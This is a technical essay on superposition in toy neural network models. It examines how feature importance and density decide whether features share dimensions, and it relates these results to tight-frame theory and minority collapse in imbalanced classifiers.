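Both models drop the least important features and have features of intermediate importance share dimensions. When features are dense, both switch abruptly between dropping a feature and giving it its own dimension. Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they replaced the quadratic function in their model with ReLU or GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

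In the quadratic model, a feature's capacity rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its importance grows. But in the model of Elhage and colleagues, it stays close to 1/2 over a large range of importance, because the feature is in an antipodal pair and a small increase in importance doesn't break up the pair.

Scherlis and colleagues found that the ReLU model with six features in three dimensions keeps a feature in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions. So whether an important feature gets its own dimension depends on what the other features would lose as a result.

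Three dimensions can hold six features as three antipodal pairs, which make no errors when only one feature is active. If the most important feature had its own dimension, the other five would have to fit into two, for instance as a pentagon, which makes small errors even when only one feature is active. Based on the losses of the best regular pentagon with one active feature, we estimate that the important feature would have to matter about 60 times as much as each of the others at a density of 0.01, and nearly 500 times as much at 0.001, for its own dimension to reduce the total loss. This threshold rises as features become sparser because sharing a line adds less loss for the important feature, while the pentagon's errors become larger by comparison. With six features in five dimensions, the important feature can have its own dimension with almost no extra loss, because the other five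 fit into four dimensions as one pair and three dedicated features.

The capacity account explains the ranking of features well and their exact shares of capacity less well. The equal-marginal-returns condition applies when the network can divide capacity into arbitrarily small parts, but the ReLU model tends strongly toward certain fractions.

### Why the two models form different shapes

The signs of the overlaps partly explain why the ReLU model forms many small shapes and the quadratic model one large block. In the quadratic model, a positive overlap raises the loss as much as a negative one of the same size, so placing features opposite each other has no special advantage. Scherlis and colleagues show that the quadratic model's loss depends only on the lengths of the vectors and their capacities, so two arrangements that match on both are equally good, even if one is regular and the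 other is not.

Vector lengths are another reason the ReLU model uses separate blocks. Within an efficiently packed block, a feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length. The quadratic model can use one block for features of unequal importance because its best solution gives the more important features longer vectors and more capacity. The ReLU model has to reproduce each feature at its actual value, so it needs ‖W_i‖² close to 1 for every feature it represents well, regardless of importance. In a single block, equal lengths would mean equal capacities. To give features different capacities without changing their lengths much, the network has to put them in separate blocks, such as a triangle, where each feature gets 2/3 of a dimension, and a pair, where each gets 1/2.

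Scherlis and colleagues explain this more cautiously, suggesting that a large block may restrict the lengths more than is best for the ReLU model's loss. Small blocks instead restrict the capacities, which must add up to a whole number in each block. Block size also affects how easily someone can interpret the network. With small blocks, one can rotate the axes so that each neuron responds to only a few features, which is impossible with one large block.

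### When features have to share neurons

In all the ReLU models so far, the hidden layer is linear, and no direction in it corresponds to a particular neuron. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with a ReLU on each hidden unit. In those models, the axes of the hidden layer matter, so we can ask whether a feature has a neuron to itself.

The first of these models stores 10 features in 5 neurons, and feature i has importance 0.75^i. It was hard to train, so the model kept for each density is the one with the lowest loss out of 1,000 trained.

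| Density | Features with their own neuron | Features that share | Neurons they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 10 | 5 |

At densities between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each keep their own neuron, and the next three share two neurons. These three use a kind of binary code, in which one feature activates the first shared neuron, one activates the second, and one activates both. A neuron with a ReLU cannot store an antipodal pair, two features in opposite directions, because it cannot output a negative number.

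Importance also affects the codes. At a density of 0.12, one of the four shared neurons seems to separate important features from unimportant ones. Each of the three more important features uses two of the other three neurons, and each of the three less important ones uses one. The code for eight features in five neurons extends the same idea. At the lowest densities, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature.

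These codes may not generalise. The task only requires the model to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU is an obstacle. When given a hidden bias, the model uses it to raise all its neurons into the range where they behave linearly. Elhage and colleagues regarded this as a significant weakness and moved on to a task that needs the nonlinearity.

### Computing with shared neurons

In the second model, features range from −1 to 1 and the network has to output their absolute values. If features don't share neurons, each needs two, one for positive values and one for negative. The main experiment has 100 features, with feature i given importance 0.8^i, and 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 features exactly.

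At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron responds to only one feature. At 0.1, a few neurons also respond slightly to other features. At 0.03, a small group of neurons represents many unimportant features, while most neurons still respond to only one. This group grows as density falls further, and at 0.001 every neuron responds to many features. In the intermediate range, the most important features tend to have neurons of their own.

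Sharing seems to start at a lower density here than when the network only has to store features. In the two-feature calculation, features whose importances differ by 20% would share below a density of about 0.5, yet the absolute-value model still has no shared neurons at 0.3. The tasks differ in several ways, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that sharing hurts performance more when the network also has to compute with the features.

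In the absolute-value model, two features can also share a neuron unequally, because the model has separate input and output weights. In the storage models, W supplies both, so feature i interferes with feature j as strongly as j interferes with i. Elhage and colleagues found neurons without this symmetry. One feature might enter a neuron with weight 2 and leave with weight 1/2, while another enters with −1/2 and leaves with 2. Each then comes out at the right strength when it is active alone with the sign that activates the neuron. But the first produces a false signal four times its own size in the second's output, while the second produces one only a quarter of its own size in the first's.

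A second neuron counters the larger false signal by pushing the affected output below zero, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero. This could let an important feature share a neuron with a minor one and get little interference, but it uses part of the second neuron.

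## Does a rare feature fare the same as an unimportant one?

Rare features and common but unimportant ones can differ in how much loss they add when a model keeps them. A kept feature can add loss by interfering with other features. Rarity can reduce this loss in proportion, while low importance often leaves most of it in place. Dropping either kind of feature adds little loss, so writers on superposition often treat the two as interchangeable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes both as easier to pack into superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) numbers its features by their "frequency or importance rank", as if one ranking served for both.

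### Two features with different densities

To see the difference, we can return to two features in one dimension and let them differ in both settings. Feature 1 has density p₁ and importance I₁, and feature 2 has density p₂ and importance I₂. An antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p₁p₂, so it costs

p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6.

If the network instead drops feature 2 and always outputs its mean, the cost is

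I₂(p₂/3 − p₂²/4).

Both expressions contain a factor of p₂. Cancelling it shows that feature 2 is worth keeping when

p₁(I₁ + I₂) < I₂(2 − 1.5p₂).

If feature 2 is very rare, the term 1.5p₂ is close to zero, so making the feature even rarer has almost no further effect. Whether it is active on one input in a thousand or one in a million, it is worth keeping if I₂ is above I₁p₁/(2 − p₁). This condition still depends on feature 2's importance and on feature 1's density.

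Suppose feature 1 has a density of 0.05 and an importance of 1. We can compare two candidates for feature 2, one of them 100 times rarer than feature 1 and the other 100 times less important.

| | Rare candidate | Unimportant candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Importance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Loss from dropping it, in millionths | 167 | 160 |
| Loss from sharing, in millionths | 8 | 421 |
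| Better choice | Share | Drop |

Dropping either candidate increases the loss by almost the same amount, but letting the unimportant one share a dimension with feature 1 increases it about 50 times as much as letting the rare one do so. The unimportant candidate is active 100 times as often, and whenever it is active together with feature 1, it interferes with the readout of that more important feature. Any feature with an importance below about 0.026 is not worth keeping if it has to share with feature 1, however rare it is.

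The result also holds if feature 2 has a shorter vector, with W = [1, −w] and w between 0 and 1. The model still reconstructs feature 1 exactly whenever feature 2 is inactive. Storing feature 2 therefore helps or hurts only when feature 2 is active, so its density cancels as before.

The result also holds for other distributions of feature values. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) makes the same comparison for a general distribution. For a sparse feature, the gain from adding it opposite an existing one is nearly proportional to its density, and the harm from interference is proportional to the probability that both are active. If the features are independent, that probability is the product of their densities. If the rare feature appears only when its partner does, the probability is p₂, the rare feature's density, and sharing a dimension helps only if the rare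 feature is the more important one.

### Why the pentagon drops its rare feature

Two dimensions can hold four features as two antipodal pairs. If three common features are already there, a rare fourth can take the empty side of a dimension and cause errors only when it is active. A fifth feature, as in the pentagon, has no empty side to take and has to overlap positively with at least one of the others. This explains the apparent conflict with the experiment with five features in two dimensions, in which the best arrangement dropped a feature once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others.

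Suppose the four common features stay at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the fifth gets the vector (1, 1) with a bias of −1, which cancels the false signal from any single common feature. When the fifth feature is active alone, its own average error falls from 1/3 to 1/12, a reduction of 1/4. But its full value also appears in the outputs of two neighbours, which adds an average error of 2/3. A shorter vector reduces both the false signals and the benefit, and the result is still worse than dropping the feature. Making the feature rarer doesn't help, because that shrinks the benefit and the added error equally.

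To make room for the fifth feature, the common features have to move and need negative biases. They then overlap positively and are reconstructed less accurately, even on inputs where the fifth is absent. In the best regular pentagon, this adds an error of about 0.016 each time a common feature is active, whereas antipodal pairs have no error when one feature is active at a time. The added error stays the same as the fifth feature becomes rarer, while the benefit of representing that feature shrinks.

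In this crowded arrangement, a rare feature fares much the same as an unimportant one. When two features overlap positively, the damage that feature i does to feature j is proportional to p_i I_j, the probability that i is active times the importance of j. A rare fifth feature sends few false signals but receives as many as before, while an unimportant one sends as many as before but the errors it receives hardly matter.

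If four of the features have a density and importance of 1, the overlap between one of them and the fifth has a weight of 1 + r, whether the fifth is r times as frequent or r times as important. Dropping the fifth feature adds r/3 to the loss either way. So when only one feature is active at a time, a regular pentagon stops being better than two pairs at the same value of r in both cases.

Elhage and colleagues say that when features vary in importance or frequency, their geometry deforms smoothly and then jumps to another shape. But their pentagon experiment varied only density, so the matching threshold for importance is a prediction. That prediction should hold less well when several features are often active together.

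### Pairing importance with frequency

The most direct experiment on importance and density together is small and exploratory. In the LessWrong post *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) trained the same ReLU model with five features in two dimensions and then with 80 features in 20 dimensions. He paired importance with density in four ways and ran each pairing with eight random seeds.

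In the small model, runs with unequal densities represented at most four of the five features, and many represented about three. For the larger model, Jain used the Frobenius norm of W, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, as a rough measure of how many features the model represented. The square of the norm approximates this number.

| Importance and density | Frobenius norm | Square of the norm |
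|---|---|---|
| Equal densities | 7.55 | 57 |
| Most important features are the most frequent | 4.98 | 25 |
| Most important features are the rarest | 6.6 | 44 |
| Densities assigned at random | 5.75 | 33 |
| Equal importance, unequal densities | 6.43 | 41 |

Many of the most important features had a dimension to themselves when they were also the most frequent, but when they were the rarest, every represented feature shared dimensions with others. Random densities gave a mixture of the two results. Jain could not say what combination of sparsity and importance leads to each result, but the condition for two features suggests an answer.

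Suppose two features have importances of 1 and 0.1, and one has a density of 0.5 and the other 0.05. Storing them as an antipodal pair gives a loss of about 0.0046 whichever feature is the rare one, because the loss depends only on the product of the densities and the sum of the importances. If the less important feature is the rare one, dropping it gives a loss of only 0.0016, so the important feature should have the dimension to itself. If the less important feature is the common one, dropping it gives a loss of 0.0104, so the two should share the dimension.

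The count of represented features is harder to interpret. Jain did not match the average density across the conditions, and the number of features a model represents depends strongly on density even when all features are equal. The figure for equal densities comes from one chosen level of sparsity, while the others are the highest norms among eight runs, and a high norm does not mean a low loss. Training in two dimensions often gets stuck, which may explain some of the variation between Jain's seeds.

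His broad conclusion that unequal densities reduce the number of represented features has better support elsewhere. Guo and colleagues made the densities more unequal while keeping the average number of active features fixed, and found that a model needed more dimensions to represent every feature.

### Why the most frequent features disappeared

In the last pairing, where the features were equally important, the model left out a few of the most frequent features and represented the rarer ones, which surprised Jain. Two readers suggested explanations in the comments.

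The first, mgfcatherall, proposed that frequent features need the most room because they often coincide with others, so dropping a couple of them might free enough space for several rare ones. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a network stores a rare feature and drops a more frequent one of equal importance, and that every dropped feature reads as zero. The network could instead drop the rare feature and give its vector and bias to the frequent one. Each activation of the stored feature would bring the same average benefit as before, after subtracting the interference it causes, but there would be more activations. The false signals it receives while inactive would also become slightly less common. So if the rare feature was worth storing, the frequent one would be a better use of the same place. This argument works for any number of independent features and dimensions, provided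 that the features' active values have the same distribution.

The second explanation, from Jake Ward, lets the bias predict a dropped feature's average value, rather than assuming that the feature reads as zero. The bias can therefore stand in for a feature that is present in nearly every input. With the best bias, the average error on a dropped feature is p/3 − p²/4, where p is the probability that the feature is present. The error peaks at 0.111 when p = 2/3, then falls to 0.083 at p = 1, the same as at p = 1/3. At p = 1 the feature is always active, so the bias misses only the variation in its strength.

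The bias can't be the whole explanation either. A feature active on fewer than a third of inputs is still cheaper to drop than one that is always active, so if only the cost of dropping mattered, the rarest would usually go first. But the two explanations work together. Suppose three equally important features with densities a > b > c compete for one dimension, which can hold an antipodal pair. Dropping the most frequent one is better than dropping the rarest when

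3(a + c) + 4b > 4.

The term 3(a + c) comes from the bias, which reduces the loss from dropping frequent features. The term 4b comes from the loss incurred by storing the most frequent feature opposite the middle one. The table gives the total loss for two sets of densities, one ten times sparser than the other.

| Arrangement | Densities 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | Densities 0.09, 0.05, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
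| Drop the most frequent and pair the others | **0.148** | 0.0285 |
| Drop the middle one and pair the others | 0.194 | 0.0169 |
| Drop the rarest and pair the others | 0.228 | **0.0113** |
| Keep only the most frequent | 0.182 | 0.0258 |

In the first set, the network's loss is lowest when it drops the most frequent feature, even though dropping the rarest would, by itself, add less to the loss. In the second, the loss is lowest when it drops the rarest. Since a is the largest of the three densities, the inequality can hold only if a is above 0.4. Jain's post does not list each feature's density, but the explanation can be tested by making every feature active on well under 40% of inputs. If the explanation is right, the effect should disappear.

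Jain replied to Ward that frequent features had not disappeared in this way when importance varied. The same calculation can account for this. If the features with densities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 have importances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is lowest, at 0.071, when the most frequent feature gets the whole dimension. If the importances are reversed, the network should drop the most frequent feature, but that feature is also the least important, so its absence would not be surprising.

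The trained biases would help show whether this is what happened. Guo and colleagues report that the biases of dropped features typically settle below zero and get stuck there, as in dead neurons. A negative bias hardly matters for the very rare features in their models. But for a feature active on 90% of inputs, it would raise the error from about 0.10 to 0.30, and dropping the feature would no longer be a good choice. If the missing features in Jain's models have biases near half their density, the network is using the bias to predict them. If the biases are negative, training probably got stuck.

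Jain also concluded that importance matters more than sparsity in deciding whether a feature gets its own dimension. The four pairings don't establish this, because which one matters more depends on how widely each varies. In the two-feature condition, sharing a dimension with a feature that is both important and frequent adds a lot to the loss, but making that feature rare is enough to prevent this.

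### Varying one setting at a time in larger models

Later studies have more features but usually hold either importance or frequency fixed. Guo and colleagues gave 10,000 features equal importance and made frequency fall as a power of the feature's rank. As they increased the number of dimensions, the model represented the most frequent features first and the rarest last. The frequent features also had more room and less interference from other features.

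This is the reverse of the order Jain saw, but the features here were far sparser than Jain's. In one of their main settings, an average of ten features are active at once, and even the most frequent feature is active on only about 0.5% of inputs. At that sparsity, the bias is almost useless as a substitute for a dropped feature. Features also far outnumber the free places, so adding another interferes with those already stored, as in the pentagon, and the rarest features bring the least benefit in return.

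Features split clearly into represented and dropped groups only when their densities are moderately unequal. When density falls with the square of the rank, the lengths of the feature vectors decrease gradually instead.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) varied importance alone in a smaller experiment. It trained a model with 32 features in 8 dimensions, all with a density of 0.05, and gave feature i an importance of 0.9^i. The model represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important. The last feature it kept was about 11% as important as the first. Eight dimensions have room for only 16 features without positive overlaps, so this model was crowded too. So in crowded models, low density and low importance can each cause a feature to be dropped when the other is the same for all features.

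Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, varied importance and frequency separately, but they studied the speed of learning. They used a fixed random matrix to assign the feature directions, so their model could not learn which features to drop. Importance in their experiments is the strength of each feature in the target output, whereas in the toy model it is a weight on the error.

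When every feature has its own dimension, their equations show that the model learns each feature at a rate proportional to its density. Importance affects how much error remains until the model learns the feature, but not how quickly it does so. If the density of feature i falls as i^(−a) and its target strength as i^(−b), the loss falls as a power of training time with exponent (a + 2b − 1)/a. For a = 1.1, raising b from 0 to 0.5 increases this exponent from 0.09 to 1. With superposition, the random directions mix the features, and the model learns them in parallel. The exponent is close to 1 whatever the values of a and b.

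A rare feature might also be missing from a trained network because training ended before the network learned it, even if the best arrangement has room for it. Without superposition, a feature that is 100 times rarer than another takes about 100 times longer to learn. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, low importance should slow learning too, because the importance multiplies the error that drives each update.

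## What can be proved about arrangements of unequal features?

The thresholds so far come mostly from small cases, worked out one at a time. There are more general proofs about unequal features, but each concerns a problem that differs from the toy model. Three of these problems are useful here: how vectors of unequal length spread out, what follows when a network uses all of its capacity, and how a classifier arranges classes of unequal size.

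### Vectors of fixed but unequal length

The problem is to choose directions for n vectors of fixed lengths in m dimensions so that their total squared overlap, Σ_{i,j} (W_i·W_j)², is as small as possible. Mathematicians call this total the frame potential. It includes each vector's overlap with itself, which is constant because the lengths are fixed.

The answer depends on the m-by-m matrix F = WWᵀ, called the frame operator. For any unit vector u, uᵀFu is the total squared projection of all the vectors onto u. The eigenvalues of F add up to L, the sum of the squared lengths, and the frame potential is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when all its terms are equal. The frame potential is therefore at least L²/m, with equality only when every eigenvalue is L/m, which means the vectors form a tight frame. According to *Preconditioning techniques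 in frame theory and probabilistic frames* (2015), Benedetto and Fickus first proved the result for unit vectors, and Casazza and colleagues extended it to other lengths.

Some sets of lengths don't allow a tight frame. In a tight frame, the squared overlaps of W_i with all the vectors, itself included, add up to ‖W_i‖²L/m. The overlap of W_i with itself already contributes ‖W_i‖⁴, so every vector must satisfy

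‖W_i‖² ≤ L/m.

*Physical laws governing finite tight frames* (Casazza, Fickus and colleagues, 2003) calls this kind of condition a fundamental inequality. *On the minimizers of the fusion frame potential* (2016) confirms that the condition is also sufficient, meaning that a tight frame exists whenever the lengths satisfy it.

If the longest vector is too long, the best arrangement gives it a dimension to itself, at right angles to all the others. The same test then applies to the remaining vectors in the remaining m − 1 dimensions. For example, take squared lengths of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 in three dimensions. The limit is 9/3 = 3, and 4 exceeds it, so the first vector gets its own dimension. The limit for the other four in the remaining two dimensions is 5/2, and all are below it, so they form a tight frame there.

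In a tight frame, the dimensionality of feature i is D_i = ‖W_i‖²m/L, so the inequality means that no feature can have more than one dimension. In the example, the dimensionalities are 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 3.

### Three vectors in a plane

In two dimensions, we can find tight frames by drawing an arrow for each vector, with length equal to the vector's squared length and angle equal to twice the vector's angle. The vectors form a tight frame exactly when the arrows, laid end to end, return to their starting point. With three vectors, the squared lengths must therefore be the sides of a triangle.

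| Squared lengths | Angle between the long line and each short line | Angle between the two short lines | Dimensionalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 60° | 60° | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| 1.5, 1, 1 | 69° | 41° | 0.86, 0.57, 0.57 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 90° | 0° | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 90° | 0° | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |

As one vector gets longer, the other two turn away from it and towards a common line. At a squared length of 2, the triangle is flat and the two shorter vectors lie on that line. Beyond 2, the triangle cannot close, and the arrangement stops changing.

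In this transition, the angles and dimensionalities change continuously until the long vector has a dimension to itself, whereas the switch between a pentagon and two antipodal pairs is a jump.

### Where length can stand in for importance

Importance does not appear in the theorem, but the theorem applies exactly to the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues. The interference part of that model's loss is twice the total squared overlap between different features, so once the lengths are fixed, minimizing the loss means minimizing the frame potential. More important features have longer vectors in that model. With three features in two dimensions, a density of 0.1 and v = 1.4, 1 and 1, the best squared lengths are about 1.37, 0.92 and 0.92, close to the proportions in the second row of the table. The most important feature gets its own dimension when its v reaches about 1.8.

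In the ReLU model, length is a poor substitute for importance, because every feature the model represents well has a squared length near 1. The theorem also can't predict which features the model drops, because it doesn't allow a vector to shrink.

We could instead keep all the lengths at 1 and weight the overlaps by importance. With a linear readout, equal densities and one active feature at a time, the overlap between features i and j has a weight proportional to I_i + I_j. For three features in a plane, giving one feature an importance of 2 and the others 1 has the same effect on the angles as giving it a squared length of 1.5, and an importance of 3 is equivalent to a squared length of 2. Varying density instead of importance gives the same weights and angles.

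The ReLU model doesn't follow this version either. Without biases, when three sparse features are equally important, giving one its own dimension and pairing the other two already has a lower loss than the triangle. So a feature doesn't have to be three times as important as the others to get its own dimension.

This is mainly because squaring an overlap removes its sign. The theorem determines the line each vector lies on, but not which way the vector points along it. For three vectors in a plane, we can always choose directions that make every overlap negative or zero. In the 1.5, 1, 1 case, the long vector is then 111 degrees from each short one, and the short ones are 139 degrees apart. With more vectors, the sign matters more. Take two pairs of perpendicular unit vectors in a plane, and turn one pair by any angle relative to the other. The total squared overlap is always 8, so all these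 arrangements are equally good by the theorem's measure. The ReLU model has a clearly lower loss when the four vectors form two antipodal pairs, because a single active feature then causes no errors.

The same problem appears with five equal features in three dimensions. The models of Elhage and colleagues arrange these features as a triangle and an antipodal pair. The total squared overlap is then 8.5, slightly above the minimum of 25/3, but no two features overlap positively.

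Minimizing the frame potential is also much easier than training the toy model. *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (2014) shows that, for unit vectors, every local minimum is a global one. At a local minimum, each vector must be an eigenvector of F, so the vectors fall into perpendicular groups with one eigenvalue per group. If two groups had different eigenvalues, the group with the higher one would contain more vectors than dimensions, and tilting some of its vectors slightly towards the other group would lower the frame potential. All the groups must therefore have the same eigenvalue. This means that a search that keeps lowering the frame potential cannot get stuck in a worse arrangement, whereas toy models often do.

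### What follows if the network uses all its capacity

*Spectral Superposition* derives how features must be arranged in any weight matrix that satisfies capacity saturation, meaning that the features' dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions, Σ D_i = m. It doesn't address which arrangement is best.

The proof compares each dimensionality D_i with the leverage score ℓ_i = W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i. The leverage scores add up to m when the vectors span the whole space. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, D_i is at most ℓ_i, and the two are equal only if W_i is an eigenvector of F. If the dimensionalities also add up to m, each must equal its leverage score, so every W_i is an eigenvector of F.

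Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features split into perpendicular blocks, each of which is a tight frame. In a block with eigenvalue λ, feature i has dimensionality ‖W_i‖²/λ.

This argument depends only on the weight matrix, not on the loss, the ReLU, or the features' importances and densities. The result therefore holds for unequal features whenever the network uses its full capacity.

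But irregular shapes can also be saturated. In the 1.5, 1, 1 arrangement, the dimensionalities of 0.86, 0.57 and 0.57 sum to 2, so it uses the plane fully. All three vectors belong to one block and form a tight frame, yet their lengths and angles differ. The paper states that a tight frame of d + 1 features in d dimensions must be a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. This example shows that the statement must also require vectors of equal length.

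An irregular shape also changes which input pattern is lost. A regular triangle maps (1, 1, 1) to zero. With squared lengths of 1.5, 1 and 1 and the directions that give negative overlaps, the lost pattern is proportional to (1, 1.73, 1.73), so the feature with the longest vector contributes least to it. With squared lengths of 2, 1 and 1, the lost pattern is (0, 1, 1), which doesn't involve that feature.

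In the toy model, an antipodal pair can also be saturated when its features have unequal dimensionalities, because any two nonzero vectors on one line use that dimension fully, whatever their lengths. In the two-feature model without biases, the best length for a feature with an importance of 0.1 and a density of 0.15 was about 0.86, opposite a vector of length 1. The shorter vector then has a dimensionality of 0.43 and the longer one 0.57, instead of 1/2 each.

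### Do models with unequal features use all their capacity?

*Spectral Superposition* supports its assumption with 3,200 training runs on models with 1,024 features. The runs covered 32 values of m, the number of dimensions, between 16 and 512 and 50 levels of sparsity between 0 and 0.99, with two random seeds for each combination. The dimensionalities added up to nearly m throughout, falling slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features were spread across several eigenvalues.

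Within each of these runs, all features had the same sparsity and an importance of 1. None of the experiments varied importance. An appendix on non-uniform sparsity reports that dimensionality still rises in proportion to squared length within a block, but its one sentence and set of plots are not enough to establish that models with unequal features are saturated.

If saturation is approximate, the conclusions hold approximately. For example, if the total dimensionality is 2% below m, the paper's bound implies that features whose dimensionality is at least 20% below their leverage score account for at most 10% of the total leverage. A small shortfall can therefore come from a small group of badly placed features while the rest are close to their ideal positions.

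However, a total near the maximum is weak evidence of order. If we narrow the two gaps beside one corner of a regular pentagon from 72 to 66 degrees and widen the other three equally, the total falls only from 2 to about 1.999. Even random directions come close to the maximum when features far outnumber dimensions. For example, 1,024 random unit vectors in 16 dimensions would have a total of about 15.8, out of a maximum of 16. The test is more demanding in 512 dimensions, where the same number of random vectors would reach only about two thirds of the maximum.

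The paper's argument about training has a similar limit. It shows that a regular tight frame stays in place when swapping the features within it leaves the loss unchanged. Equal features have this symmetry, but features of different importance or density generally don't. The symmetry could still hold if each block contained only features that are alike, such as a triangle of important features beside a pair of minor ones. If a block contains unlike features, the proof doesn't show that the block stays regular.

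### When a classifier merges its rare classes

Some proofs about classifiers include frequency directly. The last layer of a classifier has one vector for each class. The network scores a class by taking the dot product of its vector and the input's *embedding*, the output of the previous layer. If every class has the same number of training examples and training continues long after all of them are classified correctly, the class vectors form a simplex, with the same wide angle between every pair. The embeddings of each class gather at a single point, in line with that class's vector. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.

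Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied classification when some classes have more examples than others. They replaced everything below the last layer with embeddings that can take any value, subject to limits on the average squared lengths of the embeddings and the class vectors. The classes come in two sizes, and R is the ratio of examples in a majority class to examples in a minority class.

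In numerical solutions by Fang and colleagues, the angles between the minority vectors shrink as R grows. At a finite threshold, the vectors become identical, which the researchers call *minority collapse*. The network then gives the minority classes equal probabilities on every input. Fang and colleagues proved only that the differences between the minority vectors approach zero as R goes to infinity, and left open whether the vectors become exactly equal at a finite R.

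Minority collapse also differs from dropping a feature in the toy model. The minority vectors merge but keep nearly equal lengths, whereas a dropped feature's vector shrinks to zero.

The experiments used two image datasets with ten classes each and two common kinds of image network, VGG and ResNet. For a VGG network, the predicted threshold closely matched the observed one, although Fang and colleagues set the limits on length using the trained networks' weights. For a ResNet with seven majority classes, full collapse required R = 3,000 on one dataset, which leaves only two examples in each minority class, and R = 5,000 on the other, which leaves only one.

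Performance also suffers at lower ratios. With R = 1,000 and six training images per minority class, a VGG network classified only 15% to 20% of test images from the minority classes correctly. Repeating the minority examples during training raised their accuracy to between 30% and 57%, but repeating them 1,000 times, enough to balance the classes, never gave the best result.

In the simplified model, repeating each minority example ten times has exactly the same effect on the best solution as having ten times as many minority examples or giving errors on them ten times the weight, so frequency and importance are interchangeable. They have different effects in the toy model because several features can be active at once, whereas a classifier has exactly one correct class per input.

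### Unequal classes without a collapse

In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) described the geometry for unequal classes exactly. They looked for the shortest class vectors and embeddings that score the correct class at least 1 above every other class on every training example. Training favors these solutions when there is almost no penalty on the size of the weights.

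For K classes, the best solution gives the correct class a score of 1 − 1/K and every other class −1/K, however unequal the class sizes are. Class sizes change only the vectors that produce these scores. The vectors' angles and lengths follow from a singular value decomposition of the table of scores, which has one column per training example. When the classes are the same size, the vectors form a regular simplex.

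We can work out the angles for two majority and two minority classes:

| Ratio of class sizes, R | Angle between the majority vectors | Angle between the minority vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109° | 109° |
| 10 | 117° | 85° |
| 100 | 118° | 56° |
| 1,000 | 119° | 33° |

The four vectors start as a regular tetrahedron. As R grows, the minority vectors move closer together and the majority vectors move slightly further apart. The minority vectors don't merge at any finite ratio. The majority vectors also become longer than the minority ones.

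Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNets on unbalanced versions of three image datasets. The learned geometry approached this prediction much faster than it approached the regular simplex. The match was worse when the classes were more unequal, and better for the class vectors than for the embeddings. The proof describes the best solution, but gradient descent on this problem is not guaranteed to find it.

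### Why one model has a threshold and the other does not

The penalty on length explains the disagreement over whether rare classes merge. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also analysed training that minimises the sum of the loss over all examples plus a penalty of strength λ on the squared lengths of the class vectors and embeddings. They showed that minority collapse does not occur when λ is below 1/2, whatever the ratio of class sizes.

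We can find the exact threshold by starting with merged minority vectors and separating them slightly along a new direction. This doesn't change the scores of the majority examples, so only the loss on the minority examples falls. If each minority class has n examples, separating the vectors lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty when λ is below √n. The number of majority examples does not affect this threshold.

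Networks usually minimize the average loss, so adding majority examples reduces each minority example's share of the loss while the penalty stays the same. With N examples, n of them in each minority class, and a penalty of strength μ added to the average loss, the minority vectors merge when μN reaches √n. Let R be the ratio of majority to minority class size. For two majority classes and two minority classes, with five examples in each minority class, the merger happens at R ≈ 223 when μ = 0.001 and at R ≈ 21 when μ = 0.01.

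This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty makes the collapse happen earlier. The numbers don't apply directly to deep networks, which penalize the weights of the earlier layers instead of the embeddings.

### How much of this carries over to the toy model

The classifier results support the view that rare items get less room, and that this room can shrink gradually or disappear entirely. But these results concern a much less crowded space. The exact geometry assumes at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes, enough for a simplex, while the toy model often has several features per dimension.

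The classifier also has separate embeddings and class vectors, so its scores can stay regular while its vectors become irregular. In the toy model, W both embeds the features and reads them out, so any change in the lengths or angles of its columns also changes the readouts.

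## Why does the arrangement become disordered as features multiply?

Theories of large models usually treat feature directions as nearly random, because nobody can draw thousands of features in hundreds of dimensions. Guo and colleagues describe a split in earlier work between studies of a handful of features, which settle into antipodal pairs and other polytopes, and analyses of very large models, which assume many nearly perpendicular vectors and track only averages. But a large number of features isn't enough on its own to make the arrangement disordered. The 400 equal features that Elhage and colleagues trained in 30 dimensions still formed regular shapes.

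### How much a regular arrangement saves

What matters more is how many features the network stores per dimension. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the frame potential is at least n²/m. If we leave out each vector's overlap with itself and average over the other n(n − 1) terms, the mean squared overlap between different features is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For random directions, the expected value is 1/m, because the squared projections of a unit vector onto m perpendicular axes add up to 1 and no axis is special. Random placement is therefore worse than the best arrangement by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − m). For large m, this gives:

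| Features per dimension | Total squared overlap per feature, best arrangement | Total squared overlap per feature, random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | 1.01 |

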